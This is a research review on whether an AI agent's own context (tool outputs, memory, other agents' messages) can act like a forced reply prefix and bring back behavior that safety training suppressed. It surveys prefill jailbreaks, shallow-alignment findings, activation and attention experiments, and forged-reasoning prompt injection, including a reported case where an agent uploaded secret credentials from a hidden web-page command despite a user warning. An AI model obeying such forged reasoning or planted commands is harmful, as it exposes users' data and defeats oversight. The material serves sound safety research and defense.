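# When an AI agent's own context acts as a forced prefix: tool outputs, memory and messages from other agents

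## How an agent's context is put together, and the argument at issue

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots and AI agents both work this way. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a search engine, a file system or an email account, and that carries out a task over many steps. All the text a model reads before it produces the next token is its *context*. An agent's context accumulates over the task and includes its standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages it has fetched, its own notes and perhaps messages from other agents.

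Developers train models to refuse some requests and to avoid some kinds of conduct. Such training can leave the underlying ability intact, so that the behavior is only *suppressed*. One way to bring it back is to write the opening words of the model's reply and make the model continue from them. Those words are called a *forced prefix*, or prefill. Much of an agent's context is also text that somebody else wrote. If some of that text acts on the model as a forced prefix does, suppressed behavior could return during ordinary work, even though nobody has written any of the model's reply for it. *Resurfacing* means the return of a suppressed behavior because of what is in the context, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

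### One stream, divided by tags

At each step, the model computes P(next token | all earlier tokens) and draws the next token from that distribution. The earlier tokens include both the context and the reply so far. With a forced prefix, someone else fixes the first *k* tokens of the reply, and the model draws only from token *k* + 1 onward. The standard calculation has no separate input for who produced each earlier token, so the model can distinguish its own words from someone else's only by using the text.

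A *role tag* labels a stretch of the context as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what each tag should convey. The user tag marks outside text, possibly hostile, that needs an answer. The assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Models that reason before they answer also have a tag for that reasoning, and they should act on its conclusions. The tool tag marks outside content that the model should use but never obey.

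The application, not the model, attaches these tags. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, states this explicitly and also allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The user role also serves as a catch-all for data that somebody wants to give the model. A tag is therefore only as accurate as the software that writes it, and there is evidence that even accurate tags influence models only weakly.

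### Which text outranks which

Developers also train models to follow the higher-ranked role when instructions from two roles conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), with system messages at the top, user messages next and tool messages last. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule exactly in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and goes through the roles in descending order, keeping only the replies that each role's instructions permit. If a role's instructions would leave no reply, the rule skips them. For example, if the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user demands it, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the demand and refuses.

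Published versions of the ranking differ on where the model's own earlier words belong, which matters a good deal for agents that reread their notes. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks conversation history below the user and above tool output, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts both assistant and tool messages at the bottom, with no authority. Published versions also differ on harmless instructions in tool output. Guo and colleagues' set rule keeps an instruction in force if it conflicts with nothing above it, whereas the *Model Spec* gives it no authority unless a higher source has delegated some. A user does this implicitly when asking a coding agent to work in a project whose files contain instructions for contributors.

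Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on the model), then users, and adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy". The ranking does not include search results, documents or tool results. If an email contains instructions, the model should take note of that and then decide what to do based on what its operator and user want.

All these schemes rely on a few labels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck, because training fixes the labels while an agent may draw on many sources that deserve different degrees of trust. For example, a colleague's file and a stranger's web page can both arrive under the tool tag.

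The larger limitation is that the ranking covers only instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* divides each message into an instruction component, which is the behavior requested, and a data component, which is content the model processes without acting on it. The division depends on context, so the same email can be plain data in one conversation and an implied request to share project details in another. A forced prefix does not fit well in either component, because the opening words of a reply contain no request but still change what follows. So even if a model resolved every conflict between instructions correctly, a retrieved document could still shift its next words.

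*Prompt injection*, by contrast, falls within the ranking. In this attack, a model treats text from an untrusted source as if it had the authority of a trusted one. Usually, an attacker hides a command in a web page, and an agent carries it out as though its user had given it.

### A short run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds its context. The software sends the accumulated text to the model, which either writes a message to the user, ending the turn, or requests a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result and queries the model again. This cycle is called the *agent loop*, and the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results is the agent's *trajectory*. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

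In an invented example, a user wants to know which library branches open on Sundays and wants the list sent to a colleague, Maria.

| Order | Text in the context | Author | Role tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing rules and a list of tools | Developer | System or developer |
| 2 | "Find the branches that open on Sundays and email Maria the list" | User | User |
| 3 | A search query | The model | Assistant |
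| 4 | A web page with opening hours | Strangers | Tool |
| 5 | A note, "Eastside's page looks out of date", and a request that a second agent check it | The model | Assistant |
| 6 | The second agent's answer | Another model | Tool |
| 7 | The first word of the email to Maria | The model | Assistant |

When the model writes the first word of the email, the nearest text before it is the second agent's answer, separated only by the markers that close that message and open the model's turn. The user's request is five rows up, and in a real run it could be hundreds of entries away.

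The note in row 5 is a simple *scratchpad*, working text that a model writes for itself and then reads. Under Anthropic's constitution, an agent that directs others acts as their operator or user, but it receives their replies only as inputs. In row 6, the library agent's question therefore reaches the second agent with a user's authority, while the answer has no authority over the library agent.

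Bolin notes that in Codex each old prompt is an "exact prefix" of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. "Prefix" here means the entire earlier prompt, whatever its tags, whereas a forced prefix is the opening of the model's own reply. Still, every row of the table is a prefix in the plain sense that the model continues from it.

Models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary, which Codex used as the new input. A statement that came from a web page under the tool tag could then reappear as part of the model's own account of its work. Some agents also have *persistent memory*, text that the software stores after one session and adds to the context of later ones.

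### The argument

The case for resurfacing in agents has three steps.

1. Forcing the opening of a reply releases suppressed behavior.
2. Text from tools, memory or other agents can act on the model's next words as a forced opening does.
3. Suppressed behavior can therefore return in an agent loop although nobody writes in the model's turn.

Experiments give good support for the claim about forced openings, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that outside text can have the same effect. The calculation described above makes this second claim plausible, because every earlier token influences the next one through the same mechanism, but it does not prove it. A forced prefix carries the model's own tag, comes immediately before the next word, and usually breaks off partway, so the obvious continuation is to finish it. A tool output, such as a web page, carries a different tag and ends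 before the model's turn begins. The effect may depend on any or all of these differences.

Hierarchy training is another reason for doubt. After Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on their dataset, its average score across 16 robustness benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and it reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents. This is real progress against planted commands, but much weaker evidence about resurfacing, because each training task pairs a higher-priority instruction with a lower-priority message written to override it. A document can influence a model even if it wasn't written to override anything.

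Deployed systems do not always match the design. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agent software typically puts tool outputs back into the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them, and that most agents implicitly give such text high trust.

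Even if outside text can act as a forced prefix, we would still need to know how often it does. Someone who writes a forced prefix chooses the words for their effect, whereas text like the library's opening hours is written for other reasons. Resurfacing would matter in everyday use only if the kinds of text that agents meet in their work were enough to trigger it.

### Three effects that look alike

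Resurfacing is only one possible reason for an agent to misbehave after reading something. Suppose that training has made a model decline to write insults about real people. An agent built on it reads a long office chat full of insults about one employee, and the user asks for a reply to the latest message. The agent would show resurfacing if its draft contained a new insult that nobody in the chat had asked for, while the model still refused direct requests for insults.

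An agent can obey a planted command without returning to any suppressed behavior. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a web page contains a line telling language models to put a certain link in their answer. An agent that adds the link obeys a source with no authority, but adding links is something models do all the time.

An agent can also make ordinary errors, as when the library agent reads several pages of opening hours and mistakenly sends Maria the Saturday list. OpenAI classes such mistakes as execution errors, separate from the risk that a third party misleads the model, and gives incorrect medication doses as an example. Long, cluttered contexts may well make these errors more common, but an agent that confuses two days of the week is not doing something its training taught it to avoid.

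The effects can also occur together. If an attacker plants a command to do something the model normally refuses and the agent complies, it has both obeyed the wrong source and produced suppressed behavior. A study that reports only the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker or tester wanted, cannot show how much each effect contributed.

### Three tests

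One way to test whether a text causes a behavior is to check whether the behavior appears without it. If the agent insults the employee just as often when the chat log is missing, the log is not the cause. The best comparison replaces the text with neutral text of the same length, because length alone may make the agent behave somewhat worse. When the behavior is a failure to refuse, the measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, with and without the text.

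An experimenter can test whether the effect of a text depends on its position or tag by putting identical words in the model's own turn, a tool output or a user message, and by placing them early or late. If the effect persists when the text moves from the model's turn to a tool output, outside text can have the same effect as a forced opening. If it disappears, the danger is limited to people and programs that can write in the model's turn. A planted command, by contrast, should have less effect in a tool output than in a user message, at least in a model whose hierarchy training has worked.

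One test is to mark the text as foreign and see whether its effect shrinks. OpenAI advises developers to put outside data in blocks labeled as untrusted, or failing that in a structured format such as JSON, so that the model can identify where the data begins and ends. If such marking weakens the effect, the model was probably giving the text more weight than its source warranted. If the effect persists, the text influences the model even when its origin is clear. This test alone cannot distinguish resurfacing from obedience, because hierarchy training also teaches models to disregard commands in marked text. Telling them apart requires checking whether the text contains a request for the behavior.

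## What a forced opening does to a model that would refuse

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a complete reply is a product:

P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × … × P(token *n* | context, tokens 1 to *n* − 1)

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so one small factor makes the whole product small. Training can make a harmful reply very rare by lowering only the probability of its first token. A forced prefix undoes this kind of training because supplying the first token sets its probability to 1.

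This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be. Suppose a user asks how to break into a house, every reply opens with either a refusal or "Sure", and harmful text can only follow "Sure".

| Invented model | Chance of opening with "Sure" | Chance of harmful text after "Sure" | Harmful replies, model chooses its opening | Harmful replies, "Sure" forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
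| No safety training | 60% | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| Training changed only the opening | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 90% |
| Training also changed what follows | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% | 2% |

The difference between the two trained models shows only when the tester forces the opening. In an ordinary test with 330 harmful requests, a tester would expect about 0.3 harmful replies from the model whose training changed only the opening and 0.007 from the model whose training went further, so both would probably get a perfect score.

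### Safety training a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) claim that real safety training mostly changes the opening of a response, and they call such training "shallow". They compared aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (chat models that have had safety training) with the base models they were made from.

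Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P is the aligned model's distribution over the next token and Q is the base model's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*v*) × log(P(*v*) / Q(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the aligned model favors tokens to which the base model gives little probability. In the invented example, take the model with no safety training and the one whose training changed only the opening. Their divergence at the first token is about 0.91 (with natural logarithms), and after "Sure" it is zero.

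Qi and colleagues collected answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. They fed each answer token by token to the aligned model and the base model, and measured how much their next-token predictions diverged at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model predicts the next token much as its base model does.

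The researchers also tried the reverse, forcing base models to open with a refusal. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests without the forced opening, but to only 2.1% when it had to start with an apology and "I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These base models had no safety training, so they were presumably continuing the refusal the way refusals usually continue.

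Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it writes itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

The researchers then made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its responses with the first tokens of the harmful answers. The attack success rate was close to zero without forcing, and rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. But this model was less extreme than the invented one, since it still avoided harmful text in 43% of cases with 40 forced tokens.

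A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that the opening tokens matter for refusal. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on the same model from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to their original probabilities, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

### How well forced openings work on recent models

In the largest survey so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 23 strategies for wording the opening. Their main test used 179 clearly harmful requests. They tried five variants of each strategy and counted a success if any variant produced a reply that two automated judges both rated as strong help with the request.

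On most of the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded for between 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) and over 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next), and all the strategies combined succeeded for close to 100%. On the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, the best general strategy succeeded for only about 32%, and all the strategies combined for 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

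These figures describe an attacker who tries many times, which can work even without a forced opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests over 115 unforced attempts at each. The forced words account for far more of the result in the models that refused most reliably, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking.

The success rate depended on the opening's wording. A generic phrase of agreement succeeded for only 19.6% of requests on average across six large models. Agreement that named the requested topic reached 47.1%, and the best strategy reached 73.7%. These results don't fit the simplest version of the shallow-training claim, that any opening other than a refusal should work. One plausible reason for the differences is that a refusal follows "I can help" more naturally than it follows a partial answer.

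Many recent models reason before they answer, and Struppek and colleagues usually forced the start of that reasoning. Several models then wrote harmful material in their reasoning but refused in the final answer, which the researchers counted as a success because the model had already produced the material. GPT-OSS-120B mostly resisted, with 25% success across all strategies. When the researchers left its reasoning empty and forced the start of its final answer instead, success rose to at least 99%, so the reasoning had apparently provided much of the protection. Without reasoning, the model also got worse at mathematics, and its score fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all of the strategies. A forced opening can therefore both release a suppressed behavior and cause ordinary errors.

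Openings that imitated a model's own reasoning about harm worked even better against the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at 54.8%. Forged reasoning in tool outputs uses a similar imitation, but it appears outside the model's turn.

### Who can still force an opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its reply. For hosted models, this depends on the provider. Anthropic once let developers do it but has withdrawn the option. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it on any of those services. A Databricks customer, cormierjohn, describes the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, where the error message states that every conversation must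 end with a user message. However, Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported it.

The ban on forced openings doesn't necessarily keep the words out of the model's context. When a conversation ends with an assistant message, Agno's software now adds a user message after it. The assistant text stays in the context as a finished message, and the model starts a new turn.

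### What happens inside the model

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) investigated why a model that would otherwise refuse keeps going after a forced opening, which success rates don't explain. Kwon forced small open-weight models to begin with a short phrase of agreement, and read and altered their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

| Model | Parameters | Refusal rate, no forced opening | Refusal rate, forced opening |
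|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive answer could have been counted as harmful. A closer reading of 50 replies from the smallest model removes most of that doubt, because 48 contained no refusal and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful content.

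Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered after a forced opening, 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The similarity of the two high scores is not very surprising because, as Kwon acknowledges, words that come after the prompt cannot affect the activations at its last token in these models. The scores do show that the model complied even though a strong signal of harm was available.

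The harm signal still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the requests it refused tended to have higher harm scores. The link was moderate, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 would mean no link. Kwon describes the harm signal as "overpowered" by the stronger opening.

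To find where refusal breaks down, Kwon added the harm signal back into the model's activations at different points in the reply. The test covered only the first 22 tokens of the reply, which were the forced words and the 18 tokens after them. Restoring the signal over the first half, about eleven tokens, brought back refusals for 42% of requests, about as many as restoring it throughout (41%). Restoring it over the second half brought back only 6%, even at double strength, and restoring it at a single token at the start brought back 9%.

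When Kwon skipped the forced words and restored the harm signal only in the tokens the model wrote itself, at most 3% of refusals returned, so the correction had to start at the forced words. In a related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, but random changes of the same size restored 14% on average, so some of the recovery had nothing to do with harm.

A fuller correction worked better. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added it to the activations early in the reply. This restored refusals for 74% of new requests, while a random change of equal size restored none.

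### Ordinary continuation or a defeated safeguard

Two explanations fit these results. The forced words might switch off a mechanism that safety training built, or they might just make a matching continuation more likely, as any text does. Kwon tested this through attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

Blocking attention to the forced words during the early part of the reply raised refusals from 3% to 24% and reduced the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. When Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals were 1% and replies with harmful instructions were 50%. Blocking attention to the forced words later in the reply also had almost no effect.

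The most informative comparison used the base version of the same model, which had no safety training and so no refusals to suppress. Blocking attention to the forced words cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, blocking attention to the forced words cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% when the block was elsewhere. A harmful reply therefore depends on its opening even when the model has no safeguard to defeat. Kwon concludes that the forced opening works mostly through ordinary text continuation, and that a chat model falls back on refusal when the opening stops influencing its reply.

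This is good evidence about what keeps a harmful reply going, but weaker evidence about how one starts, because the block could not affect the first token after the forced words. Safety training also had some effect. When the block made compliance less likely, the freed probability shifted to refusal words about eight times as strongly in the chat model as in the base model.

Kwon reports that several other results failed their controls. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the start of the reply restored every refusal, but inserting a state taken from harmless requests did the same, which means the change had merely disrupted the reply. Adding the harm signal everywhere, including the prompt, restored up to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal relies on an internal feature separate from harm. In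 the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention still reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, ran the full set of experiments on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. A plain phrase of agreement almost eliminated refusal in these small models, whereas Struppek and colleagues found generic agreement fairly weak against large recent models. The two studies measure success differently, but the gap is wide enough that ordinary continuation may explain less of the effect in a large model with heavier safety training.

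### Attempts to make refusal last

If training leaves out replies that start badly and then recover, developers can add them to make a model less likely to continue a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal after at most 100 tokens, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with harmless requests. Attack success fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 forced tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly.

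This protection weakens as the forced opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started a range of models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. Models with the deeper kind of training refused about 40% of the time after 500 forced tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, which had held up well against short openings, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

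Their own remedy uses the marker that opens the model's turn, which software normally inserts once per reply. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished reply, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, it stops the original reply. Most well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95% after 500 forced tokens.

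In another version, a classifier reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the reply if they indicate harm. It caught nearly 100% of harmful replies at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked on models that often failed to refuse in words when the marker reappeared. This shows that those models' activations still contained information about harm, but not that the models would have acted on it.

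*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two internal signals across the forced words, one associated with the vocabulary of refusal and the other with the vocabulary of harm. Both weakened as the forced text went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level usual for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. This is compatible with Kwon's intact reading from the prompt. But Kwon also found that a harmless forced phrase could lower the harm reading more than the attack did, so readings taken on forced words partly reflect the words themselves. Yang and colleagues calibrated their signals on harmless replies, which may not fully remove this problem.

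Their defense, J-Anchor, is stronger evidence than the readings. It records both signals just before the forced words, uses them to set a target, and strengthens the refusal signal whenever it falls below that target. On three small models, it cut attack success from 54–89% to at most 3.8%. With 500 forced tokens, it cut attack success from 83–94% to at most 2.5%, although a fourth model still reached 11.5% on one benchmark. Random changes to activations worked much less well on three of the four models but almost perfectly on Gemma 4, where nearly any disturbance may be enough to break the forced reply.

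Yang and colleagues also retested Any-Depth Alignment and found that it could make models refuse too much. The version that waits for a written refusal raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound alarming from 7.6% to 40.8%. The measured increase depends heavily on the judge. Under a second automated judge, the rate rose from 6.8% to 11.6%.

A different approach uses the strong influence of the first tokens by placing a safety decision there. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. The KL divergence between trained models and untrained ones with the same instructions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, so even this training acted mostly on what comes before the answer.

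Ma and colleagues then used 104 attack conversations to test how far into a harmful answer the protection lasted. They forced a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful answer. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the safety that the decision had provided. Training helped substantially on Llama-3.1-8B but only slightly on Qwen3-8B, and in every model they tested, protection eventually declined as the forced answer got longer. They had designed the defense for attackers who control only the user's messages, so this test went beyond its intended use.

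### What the mechanism predicts for outside text

If ordinary continuation explains most of the effect, text outside the model's turn should also produce it. A model that reads a long run of insults in a tool output should become more likely to write an insult, just as it would if its own reply opened with one. The effect should be stronger when there is more such text or when the text is closer to the reply, and it should also appear in a base model.

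Kwon's experiments do not test this. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt made little difference, but the prompt contained only a request and its formatting, with no long example of the harmful behavior for the model to continue.

Other findings suggest that much of the effect depends on the reply's first positions. Five forced tokens produced most of the effect in Llama-2, and the correction in Kwon's experiment had to start at the forced words. Any-Depth Alignment gives a more direct reason to expect a weaker effect in agents. Inserting the assistant marker brought back refusals even though all the harmful text was still in the context. Agent software inserts the same marker after every tool output, so the model has to choose a first token again and has a new chance to refuse.

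A document also has less control over that choice than a forced opening has, because it can make a compliant first token more likely but not certain. Suppose a tool output made "Sure" ten times as likely in the invented model whose training changed only the opening. The chance of "Sure" would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the rate of harmful replies from 0.09% to 0.9%, compared with 90% when the opening is forced. A test with 330 requests would produce about three harmful replies, which an experimenter could mistake for noise.

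If the model is just continuing the text in its context, moving the same words from its own turn into a tool output should make their effect smaller but still measurable. If the effect depends on the words being at the start of a reply, it should disappear once a new assistant turn begins, unless the model mistakes the words for its own. A model that recognizes that it didn't write the words might resist them in either position.

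## Outside text that a model takes for its own reasoning

A new assistant turn gives a model another chance to refuse, but this may not help much if the model mistakes someone else's text for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues call the general failure *role confusion*, in which the model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of how the text is tagged. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether text outside the model's turn can have the same effect as a forced opening.

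Earlier researchers moved instructions from one role to another and found that the model's replies often stayed the same. The replies alone can't show whether the model misidentified the source of the text or identified it correctly but failed to apply the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring which role a model internally assigns to each token.

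### Role probes

A *role probe* is a classifier that reads a model's activations at one token and estimates which role's tags surround that token. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag usually also reads like a question or a request, so a probe trained on them could learn the writing style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text and put a copy of each inside every role's tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The words were identical in all the copies, so only the tags could explain a difference in the activations. The researchers also matched the positions of the passages and excluded the tag tokens from the data.

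If *h* is the list of activations at a token, the probe computes

P(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w_r* · *h* + *b_r*) / Σ exp(*w_s* · *h* + *b_s*),

where the sum runs over all the roles *s*, and training the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role. A token's *reasoning score* is the probability that the probe gives to the reasoning role. User, assistant, system and tool scores work the same way.

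Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. This was a fair test of the probe because its training data contained no conversations. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a user tag, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

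The probe could learn only the changes that tags make inside the model, so the style of the text must produce much the same change. This isn't very surprising, because text that sounds like a model's reasoning nearly always appears under the reasoning tag during training, so there is little benefit in representing the style and the tag separately.

The researchers then tested four open-weight models on 200 conversations. They kept the human messages, let each model write its own replies, and put everything inside a tool tag, as if an agent had fetched it.

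| Model | User score of the human's text, user tag | Same text, tool tag | Assistant score of the model's text, assistant tag | Same text, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The last column matters most for agents. A tool output in the model's own voice still registered almost entirely as the model's own words.

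The tags had some effect, though percentages near 100 tend to hide it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the tool tag cut the odds of the user role from roughly 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, but the style still made the user role much more likely. On the other three models, the odds fell by about half or less. The scores support the claim that the tag is a much weaker signal than the style in these four models. That claim is narrower than the one made by Willison (2026), the researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", who took the paper as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input.

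For system messages, position appears to outweigh the tag. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into scrambled, untagged conversations, its system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They also collected 160 prompts in which the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system score to user score, measured before the reply began, predicted with an AUC of 0.74 which instruction GPT-OSS-20B would follow. Prompt length had an AUC of 0.59. Role scores can therefore help predict failures that involve no forgery, though far from reliably.

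### Forged reasoning in a user's message

A model has to rely on conclusions it has already reached, or its reasoning would be useless. It might therefore trust text that it mistakes for its own reasoning more than any instruction. To test this, Ye and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, with and without a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The passage was in the same user message as the request.

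The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of requests without the passage, and to an average of 60% with it. The two GPT-OSS models and o4-mini exceeded 80%, while the three GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on three models from other developers, succeeding for 92% of requests on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

This is resurfacing as defined earlier. The models refused almost all the requests when they came alone but answered most of them when the forged passage followed. The passage added a conclusion but no new request, and the suppressed behavior returned even though nobody had written anything in the model's turn.

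To test whether persuasion explained the effect, Ye and colleagues varied the quality of the reasons. Some passages gave plausible justifications and others gave absurd ones, such as that the user's green shirt made the request acceptable. The plausible versions succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%, a smaller gap than we would expect if the passages worked by persuasion.

The researchers then had each passage rewritten in ordinary language, which removed the style but kept the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Plain instruction-following doesn't easily explain the drop, because the rewritten passages were in the same user message and claimed the same permission. Novelty alone doesn't easily explain it either, since safety training had presumably not covered the rewritten passages. The 10% is still above the rate for bare requests, so the content of the argument may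 have contributed a little.

Rewriting can change several things at once. In a finer test on a single model, changing only the sentence structure cut success from 61% to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase cut it to 42%. Changing the pronouns had almost no effect (58%). The reasoning score fell most where success fell most.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The rewritten passages averaged 29%. When Ye and colleagues ranked all 626 attempts by reasoning score, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%. Much of this gap probably repeats the difference between the two styles, because half the attempts used the original style and half the rewritten one.

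In Any-Depth Alignment, reinserting the assistant marker usually restored refusals. Here, every model began a new turn after reading the passage and wrote its own reasoning before answering, but most of the requests still got harmful answers. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, the model adopts the forged logic in its own reasoning. A new turn may stop a model from merely continuing a text without removing a conclusion that the model treats as settled. If so, forged reasoning works differently from the simple forced openings that Kwon studied, where ordinary continuation explained most of the effect.

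### Forged reasoning in a tool output

The agent experiment used the same six models. Each agent had access to a command line and a local file of secret credentials, and its task was to summarize a web page. The page contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. On 100 pages the command appeared alone, and on another 100 versions it came with a passage of forged reasoning. A separate model judged whether the agent had tried to send the file, and failed uploads counted as attempts.

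The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on five of the models and in 26% on GPT-OSS-20B. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In a transcript that Ye and colleagues reproduce, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then sent them.

Here the agent was mainly obeying a command. Coding agents upload files every day, and the page contained an explicit instruction to do so. But training discourages sending out secrets on a stranger's orders, and the forged passage appears from the transcript to have overcome that reluctance, so some behavior that training had suppressed may also have resurfaced.

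A cleaner test of resurfacing would leave a harmful request in the user's message and put only the forged reasoning in a tool output. Ye and colleagues did not test that combination, but their probe gives indirect evidence that it would work. In tool outputs, the forged reasoning had an average reasoning score of 84%, about the same as in user messages, and a tool score of only 11%. The hidden command had a user score of 51% and a tool score of 33%. If a model's trust in a passage depends on these internal roles, moving it from a user message to a tool output should make little difference.

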